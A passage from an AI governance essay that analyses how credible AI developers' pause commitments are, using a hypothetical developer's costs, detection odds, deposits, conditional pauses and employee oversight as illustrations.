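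Even a perfect record would be weak evidence with so few cases. If developers had made five clear promises to pause and kept all five, the true rate of keeping such promises could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. The real record contains perhaps one such promise. The cases come from two companies that react to each other, and the companies chose which ones to describe. The pauses were also short and mostly required little sacrifice, so they reveal little about how either company would behave if it had to give up its lead.

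### A promise that is likely to be kept may buy little safety

Outsiders may do better to ask for a promise other than the one a developer is most likely to keep. A six-week release pause stops most misuse by strangers while it lasts, but it does nothing to delay the development of more capable models. If recursive self-improvement is the main worry, a release pause would help very little, even with a 95% chance that Northgate keeps it.

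A promise of a long wait can produce a longer expected delay than a promise of a short one, even if the developer would probably break the longer promise. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. If Northgate had a 90% chance of keeping the short wait and a 40% chance of keeping the long one, the expected delay would be about 13 days for the short wait and 24 days for the long one.

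The average leaves out the harm that a broken promise can do. If Northgate secretly breaks its 90-day wait, officials and researchers may spend those months preparing too slowly. An open breach is less harmful because people can react to it. A demanding promise is therefore a better choice when someone can detect a breach, but a modest one may be better when no one can. Williams and Freund make a similar judgement about Anthropic's change of policy. They worried about losing the pledge but concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow.

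An expensive pause also serves as a warning. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had stopped because it couldn't make its models safe, this would have been a credible sign that it considered the risks serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the decision to continue is unlikely to have the same effect. Delaying a launch by a few weeks would also be a weaker warning, because companies delay launches for many ordinary reasons.

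### How to make the harder promises believable

Northgate could make a training promise more credible at almost no cost by publishing its schedule before the halt. Suppose it announces at week 12 that Heron still needs eight weeks of training. If it then kept training in secret, it would still have to launch six weeks late to avoid revealing that it had broken its promise. It would gain only six more weeks of internal use, worth about $0.3 billion, which is far less than the $1.1 billion of safety benefit and expected penalty in the table. Publishing the schedule would not be enough if Heron doubled researchers' productivity, because six weeks of secret use would then be worth $1.5 billion.

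Embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detection. If they raised it from 40% to 80%, Northgate would keep the training pause in the original example, because the benefit of the pause and the expected penalty for breaking it would total $1.9 billion, more than the pause's $1.6 billion cost. If Heron doubled productivity, the pause would cost $2.8 billion, and Northgate would still break it unless the penalty rose to about $3.1 billion.

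A deposit could supply the rest. Northgate would pay, say, $1.2 billion to an independent body at the start of the pause and get it back if evaluators confirmed that it had kept its promise. This is a reducible cost, the kind of signal that worked in Quek's experiments even when the cost was low. An honest developer would lose only the use of the money for a few weeks. The difficult part is deciding who judges a disputed breach, since so much money would put evaluators under great pressure. No frontier developer seems to have tried this.

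To make a promise harder to rewrite, a developer could commit that any change weakening its policy will take effect only after, for example, six months, and that the old version will apply to every model whose training has already begun. Northgate could still abandon the promise for later models, but not for Heron once its training had begun. Putting the promise in its legal compliance framework would also stop Northgate from dropping it quietly.

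Developers can also strengthen promises that depend on their rivals. According to Tech Trenches, a June report from Anthropic offered a pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably paused as well. The writer says Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because some competitor will always refuse. The criticism is fair as long as nobody can verify a pause and the condition covers every competitor. But if the situation is closer to a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to pause if the others do, a conditional promise is the one a developer has most reason to keep. Northgate could name the rivals that have to join, say who will check them, and set a date to start if they do. A joint pause would also cost it much less than pausing alone.

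Developers' own staff may be the most effective check on pauses that outsiders can't see. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. A company that abandons such a practice can also lose staff. In Axios' report on OpenAI's August slowdown, Freedman expected more researchers to leave if there was no pause, and several senior safety staff had already left. Employees can see whether a run has stopped and can leave if it hasn't. This check is weaker when employees hold shares that would lose value in a long pause, and it fails if most of the work is done by AI agents, which other companies can't hire away.
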